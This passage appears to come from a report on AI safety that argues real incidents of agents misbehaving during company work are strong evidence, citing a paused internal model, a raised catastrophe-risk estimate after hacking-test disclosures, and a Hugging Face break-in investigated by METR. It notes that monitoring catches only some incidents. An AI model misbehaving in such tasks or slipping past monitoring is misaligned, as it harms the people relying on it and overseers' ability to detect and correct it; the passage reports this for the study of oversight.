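When an agent misbehaves during a company's own work, the evidence doesn't depend on whether an artificial scenario was convincing. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents and built new tests from the failures. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. Incidents can also change a company's overall judgement of risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests.

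Investigators need complete logs, people who can reconstruct what an agent did, and staff who are free to explain what the logs leave out. In the Hugging Face break-in, METR showed that an outside evaluator can do this work. But the company still decides which incidents outsiders hear about, and it can report only those its own monitoring caught.
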